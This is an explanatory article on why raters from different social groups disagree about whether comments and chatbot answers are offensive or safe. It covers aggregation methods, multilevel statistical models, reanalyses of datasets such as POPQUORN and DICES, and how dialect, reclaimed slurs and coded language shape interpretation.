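# Why social groups disagree on whether AI output is offensive, helpful or safe

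## What people are asked to judge, and how a judgement is formed

Developers train and test artificial intelligence (AI) systems on people's judgements of what is offensive, helpful or safe. Contractors and paid online workers read comments, compare a chatbot's answers or review whole conversations, and record their judgements, which developers treat as the standard a system should meet. These workers often disagree. Some of the disagreement is personal or accidental, but some is between social groups, such as women and men or people from different countries, whose answers to the same question differ on average. What a system learns therefore depends on whom the developers asked and how they handled conflicting answers.

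### How ratings enter AI systems

A *rater* is a person who judges material for a dataset or a test (many papers write "annotator"). An *item* is a single text, image or conversation that a rater judges, and a *rating* is the judgement one rater records for one item. *Aggregation* means turning several ratings of an item into one, usually by majority vote or averaging.

The oldest of the main uses is the content filter, a program that flags or removes abusive text. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to build one. A developer collects comments and pays workers, often through a marketplace for small online jobs such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, to mark each one as toxic or not. The developer takes the majority answer as correct and trains a model to reproduce it on new comments. A toxic comment is commonly defined as one that is "rude,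 disrespectful, or otherwise likely to make someone leave a discussion", so raters have to guess at other people's reactions as well as report their own.

Assistants such as chatbots learn from preference data. A rater sees two or more answers to the same request and picks the best. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these picks, and then adjusts the assistant towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Conflict between raters can be hard to see in this data. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) analysed a version of PRISM, a public preference dataset, in which about 1,400 people gave some 8,000 ratings of some 8,000 different items, so hardly any two people judged the same thing. If the developer fits everyone's picks with a single score, the reward model combines their judgements without a vote.

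Safety tests use ratings as their measure of safety. Raters read conversations between people and a chatbot and say whether the replies were safe. DICES, a dataset built to study disagreement on this question, has unusually many ratings per conversation. Sorensen and colleagues' version holds about 65,000 ratings of 990 conversations, or about 66 each.

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 research papers from 2020 to 2025, describes a shift towards people checking labels proposed by a model instead of making each judgement from scratch. Workers tend to confirm a plausible suggestion because disagreeing takes more effort. Recorded disagreement could therefore fall even if people's views differ as much as before.

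### What a majority vote removes

In an invented example, five raters judge whether a comment on a neighbourhood forum is offensive: "Funny how quiet this street was before the new families moved in." Three read it as a grumble about noise and answer no. The other two, who came to the country as immigrants, take "new families" to mean people like themselves and answer yes. The developer stores the majority answer, "not offensive", which is also the label for a comment about parking that nobody minded. A filter trained on these labels therefore gets no information about the raters' disagreement over the first comment.

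Hiring more raters makes this worse. Suppose that immigrants are a fifth of the population, and that 80% of them find the comment offensive, compared with 10% of everyone else. Overall, 24% of the population finds it offensive (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1). A majority of five randomly drawn raters will call it offensive about 9% of the time, and a majority of fifteen only about 1% of the time. With five raters per item, about a third of items (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) have no immigrant rater. Averaging the ratings loses less information, because a value of 0.24 shows that raters disagreed, but a crude joke that 24% of every group finds offensive would get the same value.

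*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) points out that a majority vote does not discard ratings at random, and cites a finding that aggregated labels agree disproportionately with white raters. This does not prove that the final decision is wrong. A filter has to remove a comment or leave it up, so somebody must eventually reduce the ratings to one answer. But if that happens when the dataset is made, nobody can later see who disagreed or ask whose view should count for a particular comment.

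### Facts, opinions and mistakes

Pooling answers has a good record on questions of fact. Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* retells the story of a crowd that guessed the weight of an ox at a livestock competition. The average guess was 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. The method worked because the ox had a true weight and the errors above and below it cancelled out, but the offensiveness of a comment can't be measured on a scale. If immigrants and non-immigrants read the forum comment differently, averaging their answers gives a compromise between two readings, and it is not obvious what that compromise estimates.

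The line between questions that have a single right answer and questions that don't is not always clear. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, gives "Does this image contain a bird?" as a question on which a single right answer makes sense, and "Is this comment toxic?" as one on which it often does not. Yet Fleisig and colleagues report that raters have disagreed about birds too, because some of them did not count a picture of a bird as a bird. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, instead place questions on a spectrum according to how far people agree about them. Agreement on grading slides of ovarian cancer, for example, can be as low as 0.25 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But a question's place on this spectrum doesn't show why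 people disagree. Raters may disagree about a slide because it is hard to read, and about a joke because they object to different things, and kappa can be equally low for both.

Some disagreement is plain error. Raters misclick and get tired, and Zhang and colleagues describe workers who scan for swear words without reading the comment. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, cite a study of four language tasks in which raters gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time. A difference between two answers by the same person cannot come from a difference between social groups, so any comparison of groups has to allow for this background wobble. (Not all of it is carelessness. People also change their minds.)

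Researchers can distinguish careless raters from dissenting ones up to a point. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) compared each worker's answers with those of the rest of the crowd, and then with those of each other worker individually. They classed workers as low quality only if they consistently disagreed with the crowd and did not generally agree with any other worker. This protects dissenters who share their views with other raters, but the only immigrant in a pool of raters might well be classed as low quality.

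Disagreement also doesn't seem to come mainly from rushing. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) tracked raters' mouse movements to see what they read before choosing between two responses, and found that long reading times went with lower agreement. The long reading times could reflect confusion as easily as considered dissent.

### From noise to information

For decades, the standard mathematical approach to combining ratings did not allow for legitimate disagreement. Xu and Jurgens trace it to a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, which assumes that every item *i* has one hidden true label *z*ᵢ and every rater *j* has a characteristic pattern of errors *a*ⱼ. The probability of a rating *y*ᵢⱼ is then *p*(*y*ᵢⱼ | *z*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ), and an algorithm estimates the true labels and error patterns together. The model is useful for catching bad workers. If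 a person consistently reads certain items differently from the majority, though, the model can only count the difference as error and rate that person as unreliable.

In 2015, Aroyo and Welty used sentences from medical texts to argue against the assumption that each example has one true label. Their workers agreed that a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus expresses a treatment. They disagreed about a sentence saying that, with antibiotics in short supply, people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. This disagreement was informative because the second sentence is vague about what treats what. Aroyo and Welty also claimed that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative". Their typhus example can't support so broad a claim, and the practical case for keeping disagreement doesn't depend on it.

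Their evidence concerned ambiguous items. Data perspectivism, as Basile and colleagues named it, extended the argument to differences between people. It holds that differing ratings of a subjective item can all be valid and should be kept. In its weak form, developers gather many ratings per item but may still reduce them to one label. In its strong form, they keep all the ratings through training and testing. Plank proposed the term "human label variation" in 2022, because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold, and reserved "error" for mistakes such as slips of attention. By October 2026, *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a paper on unstated premises in political argument, described the single correct label as the traditional assumption and perspectivism as an established line of work. Practice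 has changed more slowly. Munir and colleagues still call majority voting the standard way to settle disagreement, and Plank noticed that most papers proposing new methods for learning from variation still tested them against a single label per item.

Differing ratings can all be valid, but they aren't always. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a rater who finds an insult to a favourite sports team toxic but a similar insult to the opposing team acceptable. This rater is sincere and consistent, but hardly anyone would want the preference built into a filter. Deciding which differences to keep requires a value judgement that cannot be derived from statistics.

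### Where the causes lie

Zhang and colleagues sort the causes of disagreement over toxic comments under four headings.

| Source of disagreement | Examples |
|---|---|
| The rater | Background and experience, personal opinions, working habits such as looking for swear words |
| The item | New slang, mixed languages, coded insults, abuse that the writer quotes in order to criticise it |
| The task | Vague instructions, missing context that each rater fills in differently |
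| Chance | Misclicks, borderline items that the same rater would judge differently on another day |

The headings overlap, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge by drawing them as intersecting ovals. A new slang word, for example, is a feature of the item, but it causes disagreement only because some raters know it and others do not. Oddly, they discuss social background, including nationality, race and past harassment, mostly as a difficulty in recruiting "subject matter experts", as though raters who have lived through something simply know more than the others. That is sometimes right, but raters who know the same things can also differ in how much those things bother them.

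A list of locations also leaves open how a cause does its work. Nationality might change a rating because the rater does not recognise an insult, or because the rater recognises it and thinks little of it. To keep such possibilities apart, it helps to follow a single rating from item to record. With the forum comment, raters can part company at five points:

1. **What the words mean.** One rater takes "new families" to mean households with small children, another takes it to mean immigrants.
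2. **What harm or benefit they see.** Among those who think of immigrants, one foresees neighbours turning hostile and another sees only somebody letting off steam.
3. **How much it matters.** Two raters may expect the same hurt feelings, and one of them may care more about a resident's freedom to complain.
4. **Where they set the bar.** "Offensive" may begin at rudeness for one person and at slurs for another.
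5. **How the form records it.** A rater who finds the comment slightly offensive can say so on a five-point scale and has to round up or down on a yes-or-no form.

The same path works for an assistant's answer, with usefulness to the person asking in place of harm.

This order is only for ease of explanation, and nobody has established that raters pass through five stages. The closest to an accepted model comes from survey research, which divides answering a question into comprehension, retrieval of relevant memories, judgement, and selection of a response. *Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025) summarises this model and its main qualification, that people often skip or shorten these steps and settle for an answer that seems good enough. A worker who spots a swear word and immediately clicks "toxic", for example, has skipped most of them. Reading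 and judging probably also overlap, since de Langis and colleagues found that raters re-read a response in about half of all trials, most often the one they ended up choosing.

*Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) reviews survey research and notes that the wording and order of questions affect answers about opinions more than answers about facts, which gives some reason to expect problems at the last step.

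### Why datasets record age and not experience

Three of the five steps depend on what a rater has experienced or cares about, but datasets contain very little information about either. Many do not keep individual ratings. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) found 103 datasets on the quality of arguments, of which 24 included them. Of 21 datasets that do keep individual ratings, 14 have no information about the raters, according to *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024). Of the 24 datasets Xu and Jurgens collected that do describe their raters, 22 record gender, 20 age and 12 race or ethnicity, while two include a measure of moral values and one includes past experience of toxic content.

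Convenience explains much of this. A rater can tick a box for age in a second, while a questionnaire on moral values takes longer, and raters have to be paid for that time. Platforms also offer ready-made filters. Zhang and colleagues note that Amazon Mechanical Turk lets employers filter workers by age, income and even stock ownership for an extra fee, but no such list could cover every experience that might matter, and employers often do not know which experience to ask for. Fleisig and colleagues add that companies count formal training as expertise and rarely recruit people for what they have lived through. Detailed questions about raters' lives also reduce their privacy.

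Guidelines for documenting datasets call for demographic information about raters so that readers can check whether the raters resemble the public. Fleisig and colleagues argue that people from different backgrounds should be heard even if they turn out to agree.

When a researcher uses a rater's recorded gender or ethnicity to explain a rating, that trait becomes a demographic proxy, a stand-in for experience or values that nobody measured. If women rate a set of comments as more offensive than men do, the gap might come from experience of harassment, different views of free speech, or a lower threshold for calling something "offensive", and a researcher cannot tell which from gender alone. The recorded trait may also be wrong, since some workers misstate who they are to qualify for better-paid tasks.

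*Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) raises the further problem that people may have relevant experience but not draw on it while rating. In the study, 104 people in the United States and Canada judged ambiguous posts about immigration, religion and gender. Half were chosen for their direct experience of the topic. These raters felt that the posts had more to do with them than the other raters did (3.38 against 2.97 on a five-point scale), but did not rate them as detectably more harmful. However, a short guided conversation about the rater's own life just before the task raised harm ratings from 2.78 to 3.12 out of 5. The sample was small, and the posts were deliberately hard cases. The raters may also have sensed what the researchers hoped to see, but that would probably have made their ratings more alike, and agreement among them fell after the conversation.

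## How much of the disagreement lies between groups

Age or gender can help explain a rating only to the extent that people of the same age or gender rate alike. Researchers often find gaps between two groups' average ratings that are too consistent to be due to chance, in datasets where the members of each group disagree with one another nearly as much as with outsiders. Such a gap can be real and still be of little use in predicting how any one person will rate.

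### A half-point gap

In an invented example, six raters judge the same comments for offensiveness on a five-point scale. The three raters in group A average 1, 2 and 3, and the three in group B average 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. Group B is half a point stricter on average (2.5 versus 2).

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, splits into a part between groups and a part within them. The mean of all six raters is 2.25. Each group's mean lies 0.25 from it, so the part between groups is 0.25² = 0.0625. The raters in each group lie 1, 0 and 1 points from their group's mean, so the part within groups is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 ≈ 0.667. The total is about 0.729, of which 9% is variation between groups and 91% is variation within them.

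The B rater is stricter in six of the nine possible pairs of an A rater and a B rater. Always guessing that the B rater is stricter would be wrong a third of the time, compared with half for a coin toss. Knowing a rater's group also improves a guess at that rater's average only slightly, reducing the typical error from 0.85 points to 0.82.

With only six people, the gap could easily be luck. If each of the six averages belonged to a hundred people instead of one, the gap would be more than seven standard errors, too large to plausibly be chance. (A standard error is how much an estimate typically varies from one sample of people to the next.) Recruiting more raters makes us more certain that the groups differ, but it doesn't make the difference bigger. The gap would still make up 9% of the variance, and the B rater would still be stricter in six pairs out of nine.

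Inferring an individual's judgement from a group average is called the ecological fallacy. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of white raters, who may on average be more likely to label African American English as toxic, although this is not true of every white rater. In the invented example, the B rater who averages 1.5 is more lenient than two of the three A raters. A group average can still serve as a starting guess about a stranger, as Orlikowski and colleagues allow, but it isn't a very good one.

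The gap between the groups matters even with this much overlap. If a filter removes comments with an average rating above 2.25, a typical comment stays up when developers hire only A raters and comes down when they hire only B raters.

### Separating the person from the group

In real datasets some comments are much worse than others, and each rater usually sees only a fraction of them. The standard tool for this situation is a multilevel model, a regression that estimates the effects of the group, the individual rater and the item together. For a single trait with two groups it looks like this:

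*y*ᵢⱼ = *μ* + *βg*ⱼ + *u*ⱼ + *v*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ

- *y*ᵢⱼ is the rating that rater *j* gives item *i*.
- *μ* is the overall mean, 2.25 in the example.
- *βg*ⱼ is the group effect. If *g* is −½ for group A and +½ for group B, then *β* is the gap between them, here 0.5. A model with several traits has one such term for each.
- *u*ⱼ is the rater effect: how much stricter or more lenient this person is than the average member of the same group, across all items. In the example it is −1, 0 or 1. The spread of these values is the rater variance.
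- *v*ᵢ is the item effect: how much worse this comment is than the average comment.
- *e*ᵢⱼ is the error, which covers everything else, from misclicks to one person's particular reaction to one comment.

*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) fitted models of this form to eight safety datasets. Many earlier analyses left out the rater effect, so they treated every rating as independent evidence about the group, which makes the gap look far more certain than it is. Suppose the six raters each judge fifty equally offensive comments and give their usual rating every time. With these 300 ratings, a model without *u*ⱼ puts the half-point gap at more than five standard errors. A model with *u*ⱼ estimates the same gap but puts it at less than one standard error, because there are still only six raters and the next three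 B raters might be quite different.

If B raters happened to receive nastier comments, leaving out the item effect would make their higher ratings look like strictness.

### The POPQUORN dispute

This overturned a well-known result. For the POPQUORN dataset, Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, recruited 262 people who matched the US population in sex, age and race. Each person rated about fifty Reddit comments for offensiveness from 1 to 5, for a total of 13,036 ratings of 1,500 comments. Pei and Jurgens's model had an item effect but no rater effect. Ratings did not differ significantly between men and women or between levels of education (a difference is significant if chance alone would rarely produce one so large). But compared with Asian raters, Black raters scored comments 0.18 points higher and Hispanic raters 0.41 points lower. People aged 60 to 64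 scored them 0.31 points higher than the youngest raters. Pei and Jurgens concluded that race makes a significant difference, and that a filter trained on white people's ratings might underestimate how offensive a comment is to Black people.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, refitted this model with and without a rater effect. For Black raters compared with Asian raters, the results were:

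| Model | Estimated gap | Standard error | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item effect only | 0.183 | 0.045 | Less than 0.001 |
| Item and rater effects | 0.187 | 0.160 | 0.24 |

The estimate barely moved, but its standard error grew about 3.6 times. The same happened for the other traits, and no difference remained significant. The original analysis had, in effect, treated 13,036 ratings from 262 people as independent evidence about race. Theory predicts an increase of about this size. With *m* ratings per person, the standard error of a group gap grows by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* is the share of the variation, after allowing for the items, that comes from stable differences between raters. With fifty ratings each, a factor of 3.6 implies that *ρ* is about a quarter.

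After the correction, the POPQUORN ratings don't show whether Black and Asian Americans judge comments alike. The gap is 0.187 with a standard error of 0.160, so the true difference could plausibly be anything from slightly negative to half a point in the original direction. If the true gap is about 0.19, an estimate of that size would need some 740 raters, nearly three times as many, to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

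### Hundreds of possible effects in four datasets

The refitted model is an appendix to a much larger analysis. Maurer and colleagues used four English-language datasets of harmful comments: POPQUORN, the Measuring Hate Speech corpus (1,385 raters after cleaning), the international D3CODE (4,309 raters) and CTDP (10,958 raters). They wanted to know which people disagree about which comments, so in addition to describing the raters, they counted features of the comments such as slurs, long words and expressions of uncertainty. Their models included these features, the raters' traits, pairs of traits, combinations of a trait with a feature, and rater and item effects.

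That made 455 candidate effects for POPQUORN and 1,652 for CTDP, enough that some will look important by chance. To guard against this, Maurer and colleagues used a horseshoe prior, a starting assumption that most effects are close to zero. It pulls weak or uncertain estimates strongly towards zero and leaves strong ones mostly unchanged. An effect counted as "surviving" only if its 90% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 90% probability given the model and the data, excluded zero.

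Seven effects remained in POPQUORN, and none was a rater trait on its own. Five were features of the wording, such as negative or hateful words. The other two combined a rater trait with a feature of the wording. Hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's, and men and women reacted differently to comments that named a person.

In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, 11 of the 15 surviving effects were features of the wording, and again no rater trait survived on its own. But age mattered in combination with political ideology. Older conservatives gave lower hate ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. Averaging over all raters can hide the effect of age because these patterns run in opposite directions.

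Another surviving effect is a reason to be cautious about the method. Hindu raters appeared to react differently to comments full of slang, misspellings and non-Latin characters. Maurer and colleagues found that more Hindu raters had happened to receive such comments, and that they tended to rate them as not hateful. They attributed the apparent difference to which raters received which comments.

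Maurer and colleagues used D3CODE to test whether the effects would recur with new people. They randomly split the raters into two halves that had similar traits and had judged the same pool of comments, then fitted a model to each half. Only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both. The effect of a rater's score for "care", a measure of how much a person values protecting others from harm, appeared in both halves, while a difference in how Egyptian raters responded to abusive words appeared in only one. They take the mismatches as a sign of variation within groups.

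They may be right, but real effects could produce the same result. Suppose a small but real effect has a two-in-three chance of being detected in each half of the raters. It will be detected in both halves with probability 4/9 and in exactly one half with probability 4/9, so only half of such effects that are detected at all will recur. A strict cut-off makes a mismatch more likely, because an effect can fall just above it in one half and just below it in the other.

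Maurer and colleagues fitted models to three random subsets of CTDP, each with different raters and comments, because the full dataset was too large to analyse. Only two rater characteristics remained in the models for all three subsets: whether the rater was fine with seeing the comment, and whether the rater wanted it removed. Maurer and colleagues suggest that such attitudes to a particular item may account for more of the variation than broad demographic traits.

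This is true but nearly circular. Someone who has just rated a comment as extremely toxic is unlikely to be fine with seeing it, so both answers nearly restate the rating rather than explain it. Controlling for them can also hide the effects of other traits. If religious raters find a comment more toxic and therefore want it removed, religion will appear to have little effect in a model that holds the wish for removal constant. The CTDP result therefore can't show that demographic traits matter less than attitudes.

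The horseshoe prior may also hide small real effects, and Maurer and colleagues call their method "quite a conservative approach". It doesn't explain the missing race effect in POPQUORN, because the refitted models in the table did not use it. It may have affected the D3CODE result, where no demographic trait survived on its own in both halves. Saakyan and colleagues, who kept the rater effect but did not use the shrinkage, found that age, gender and similar traits improved the model for D3CODE by more than chance could explain (*p* < 0.001), although those traits accounted for less than 1% of the rater variance.

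### How large the group share is

Saakyan and colleagues found that demographic traits (age, gender and, where available, ethnicity) contributed significantly in six of their eight datasets. On average, adding these traits to the model reduced the rater variance, meaning the stable differences between people, by only about 5%. Adding the raters' cultural zone instead (a cluster of countries with similar values) reduced it by about the same amount.

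Two of the datasets show that statistical significance is a poor guide to the size of an effect. In D3CODE, which has thousands of raters, demographic traits explained 0.8% of the rater variance and were highly significant. In NLPositionality, which has about 500 raters, they explained 10.5% but were not significant.

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured something slightly different, the share of all variation in ratings that rater traits explain. That variation includes differences between texts, so the shares are smaller, ranging from 0.5% to 10.6% across ten sets of ratings. For comparison, Hu and Collier applied the same kind of analysis to how Americans said they voted in the 2012 presidential election.

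| Judgement | Explained by rater traits | Explained by differences between texts |
|---|---|---|
| Social acceptability (NLPositionality) | 0.5% | 50.8% |
| Offensiveness (POPQUORN) | 2.9% | 29.0% |
| Irony (EPIC) | 9.1% | 19.8% |
| Toxicity (CTDP) | 10.6% | 24.3% |
| Presidential vote | 71.9% | Does not apply |

The comparison slightly favors the vote, because everyone answered the same question, while raters judged different texts. After differences between texts are removed, rater traits explain about 4% of the remaining variation in POPQUORN and 14% in CTDP, still far below the 72% for the vote. CTDP may come out highest because it also recorded attitudes and habits. Knowing a person's background helps a good deal in predicting their vote, but very little in predicting whether they will find a given Reddit comment offensive.

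Hu and Collier left out the rater effect but reported that adding it gave very similar estimates. The estimates also hardly changed in the POPQUORN refit. Leaving out the rater effect is a serious problem for a claim that a difference is statistically significant, but much less so for a rough measure of its size.

The same caution applies to *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were. Ten of 13 rater characteristics were significant predictors, and together they explained 2.3% of the variance. Traits could never explain much here, as the paper acknowledges, because most of the variation lies between the requests. But the model has no rater effect, so the significance tests count each of the 100 people 150 times. Adding combinations of traits raised the share of variance explained to 6.9%, with 24 predictors. In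 an ordinary regression, 24 irrelevant predictors would explain about a quarter of the variance between 100 people by chance, so some of that rise is probably due to chance too.

Where raters come from can explain more of their disagreement than their age or gender, but it usually still explains only a small share. In D3CODE, Saakyan and colleagues found that accounting for raters' cultural zone cut the rater variance by 5.2%, compared with 0.8% for demographic traits.

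At least one dataset, *iNews* (2025), is an exception. It records emotional reactions to news posts and unusually detailed information about its raters. The posts alone explained 13.1% of the variance in how strongly people felt, and adding the rater information raised this to 28.6%. A model given each rater's identity reached 31.7%, so the recorded characteristics captured most of the stable differences between raters. The result is less surprising than it looks, because how strongly people react to news is not the same as whether they find it offensive, and a long enough list of characteristics begins to identify individuals.

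Demographic information can still be useful for some purposes when only a small share of the disagreement lies between groups. *Everyone's Voice Matters* (Wan, Kim and Kang, 2023) found that giving a model demographic information about the raters helped it predict how much they would disagree about a text, which is easier than predicting what any one of them will say.

### Combined traits and particular items

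Single traits may be too coarse to explain the disagreement. Orlikowski and colleagues make this point using intersectionality, the idea that a combination of traits can bring experiences that none of them brings alone. They note that being a man means something different depending on a person's education. The opposite age patterns among liberals and conservatives are another example, because age and politics mattered in combination but neither did by itself.

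*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) found something similar in 252 people's safety ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations, using a model that accounted for differences between raters and between conversations. Neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone. In combination, South Asian women were more likely than white raters to report a safety problem, and East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than white men to call a conversation unsafe. These differences are large, but the dataset's "Asian" category, which excludes South Asians, has only 24 men and women in total, so the estimate for East Asian women depends on very few people.

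Adding demographic traits and the phase of data collection raised the variance this model explained only from 58.8% to 60.4%. This increase does not measure the size of the group differences, because the rater effect already accounted for everything stable about each person, including whatever they shared with their group.

Combining demographic traits can also seem to explain more of the disagreement than it does. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) reports that grouping the raters in DICES, the chatbot safety dataset, by gender alone hardly reduced the disagreement within groups, while grouping them by gender, ethnicity, age, locality and education together reduced it substantially. Part of any such reduction is automatic, because dividing raters more finely leaves fewer people in each group to disagree.

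A more demanding test is whether members of a group agree with one another more than with outsiders. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) applied it to safety ratings of AI-generated images and found that combining gender with age did not produce groups that think alike. On a scale where 0 again means chance agreement, Millennial men scored 0.261 among themselves and 0.246 with everyone else. One Generation X group scored 0.235 among themselves and 0.239 with everyone else, so its members agreed slightly more with outsiders than with one another.

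All these figures average over many items, and an average can hide a large difference on a few of them. In one of the conversations that Homan and colleagues studied, a user writes "let's look for the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Sixteen of the 23 Black raters (70%) called this unsafe, compared with nine of the 25 white raters (36%). Homan and colleagues suggest that generations of racist violence have made Black Americans more sensitive to the subject. Most conversations in the dataset have nothing to do with lynching, so a gap like this shrinks when a model averages across all of them. Yet even on this conversation, race accounts for only about 11% of the variance among those 48 people, because raters also disagreed within each group.

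## Reading the same words differently: dialect, reclaimed slurs and coded language

Two people with the same standards will still give different ratings if they understand a comment differently. Interpretation is the first point at which raters can diverge, and the resulting disagreement is easy to mistake for a difference in sensitivity. For their experiment on lived experience, Munir and colleagues chose only posts that someone with direct experience of the targeted group would plausibly interpret differently, not just find more offensive.

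Dialect can lead people to read the same words differently. In African American English (AAE), which many Black Americans speak at least some of the time, "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday". A reader who doesn't know this may take it for a crude remark about the man's body.

People also reclaim slurs by using among themselves a word that others have used against them. Raters in *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025) disagreed about "Me during f*g pride month", probably because some read the word as an insult and others as a gay writer's name for himself.

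To understand irony, a reader has to notice that the writer doesn't mean the words literally. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) quotes a post that strings slurs together in a dim-witted voice ("Durr...") and then attacks people who talk that way, but a reader who misses the mockery sees only the slurs.

Coded phrases, or dog whistles, have an innocent meaning for most people and a hostile one for those who know the code. When a politician attacks "cosmopolitan" elites, many listeners hear a complaint about worldly people, while others recognise an attack on Jews. According to *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023), which presents a glossary of such phrases, listeners work out the hostile meaning from the words and what they know about the kind of person who uses them. The speaker can always claim to have meant only the innocent one.

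A rater's ethnicity or religion doesn't reliably predict whether they know a coded phrase, because the people who know it best may be those who use it against the group it targets. The researchers who compiled the glossary were outsiders to nearly all the communities that use these phrases, and could not expect white supremacists to check their entries. Coded phrases also fall out of use as outsiders learn what they mean, so a rater's knowledge goes out of date.

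### Telling raters about the author

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known experiment on dialect, which began with two widely used collections of tweets. The more a tweet's vocabulary resembled African American English (AAE), the more likely it was to be labelled "offensive" in one collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the other (0.35). A filter trained on the first collection wrongly flagged 46% of the AAE tweets that raters had not called offensive, compared with 9% of such tweets in white-aligned English.

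These correlations don't prove that anyone misread the tweets. The researchers who built the first collection had searched Twitter for terms from a database of hate speech, which could have brought in different kinds of tweets from different dialects. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets and three separate sets of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. One set saw only the tweet. Another also saw which dialect a program had detected, and the third saw that the author was probably Black. The workers said whether each tweet was offensive to them, and whether it could be offensive to anyone. For the AAE tweets, the share of "yes" answers was:

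| What raters saw | Offensive to me | Could offend someone |
|---|---|---|
| The tweet only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| The tweet and its dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| The tweet and its author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

All the drops were statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. But Sap and colleagues used a simple t-test on ratings from only 334 people, so the problem that undid the race result in POPQUORN could arise here too. The main result would probably still hold. If a quarter of the variation came from stable differences between raters, as in POPQUORN, and each worker rated about the same number of tweets, the drop in the last column would still be about three standard errors.

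The reason the ratings fell is less clear. The instructions for both informed groups explained that certain words are harmless in AAE or when Black people use them, and the race version gave "I got my black ass handed to me during this basketball game" as an example of a tweet that isn't toxic. This partly told workers how to rate the tweets. Some may have learned what a phrase meant. Others may have already understood it and decided that a Black author was entitled to use it, or, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge, may not have wanted to seem prejudiced. About three quarters of the workers were white, and the experiment did not compare them with Black workers, so it shows that background information changes ratings but does not measure a gap between groups. Unfamiliarity may not be the only thing that raises toxicity ratings of AAE, since Maurer and colleagues cite a finding that more conservative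 raters score it as more toxic.

More recent work has asked raters what the writer of a tweet feels, a question that comes before whether the tweet is offensive. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) had raters from inside and outside the African American English-speaking community label the emotions in tweets. Agreement between pairs of raters averaged only 0.32 on the kappa scale, and they agreed less on fear than on anger or joy.

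### Disagreement within the group

Developers could avoid misreadings by hiring in-group raters (people who belong to the group an item is about) if the only cause were ignorance of a community's language. Chance and colleagues tested this with reclaimed slurs. They recruited six Black raters for the n-word, six LGBTQIA+ raters for a slur against gay men (the f-slur) and nine women for "bitch". Each group judged 100 posts containing its word.

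The raters agreed little. They agreed most on whether the word was derogatory, but even there Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was only 0.19 for the n-word, 0.27 for the f-slur and 0.33 for "bitch". On whether the writer was using the word with pride, as a sign of friendship, or in neither way, alpha ranged from 0.05 to 0.18. All the raters of a post gave the same answer to this question for only 3–7% of posts, and that answer was nearly always "neither".

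Sometimes raters disagreed because one recognized a reference that another didn't. One rater took "B*tches want a lemonade moment so bad" as a reference to Beyoncé, and another thought it was nonsense. In other cases, they had different histories with the word. Chance and colleagues interviewed seven people, one of whom is trans and did not reclaim the f-slur because they thought of it as a word for gay men who aren't trans. Another had grown up in Nigeria, where the f-slur was more common than the n-word.

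Part of the low agreement surely arose because the raters had no training, some were not native English speakers, and many found it hard to tell the two kinds of reclaiming apart. Alpha can also be low when nearly everyone gives the same answer, because it subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Chance and colleagues acknowledge that 21 people recruited through professional networks such as Black in AI and Queer in AI can't represent their communities, but even an unrepresentative sample is enough to show that in-group raters can disagree.

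Chance and colleagues also asked each rater twice whether a moderation system should report the post as hate speech, first supposing that the author belonged to the group and then supposing that the author did not. A model trained to predict the answers relied most on the author's supposed membership, followed by whether the rater found the word derogatory and whether the author had aimed it at themselves. Membership's importance is partly a result of the study's design, because each judgement appeared in the data twice and membership was the only predictor that differed between the copies. Its importance also varied by word, and for the n-word the model relied more on whether the use seemed derogatory. Raters seemed more likely to change their answer according to the author's membership when the author used the slur with pride, but the sample was too small for this to be statistically significant.

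The last step was a comparison with Perspective API, a tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw that scores text for toxicity. (In 2018 it had scored "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95% and "I saw him yesterday" at 6%, as Sap and colleagues reported.) For each post, Chance and colleagues took the difference between the tool's "identity attack" score, from 0 to 1, and the share of raters who wanted the post reported. The average differences were:

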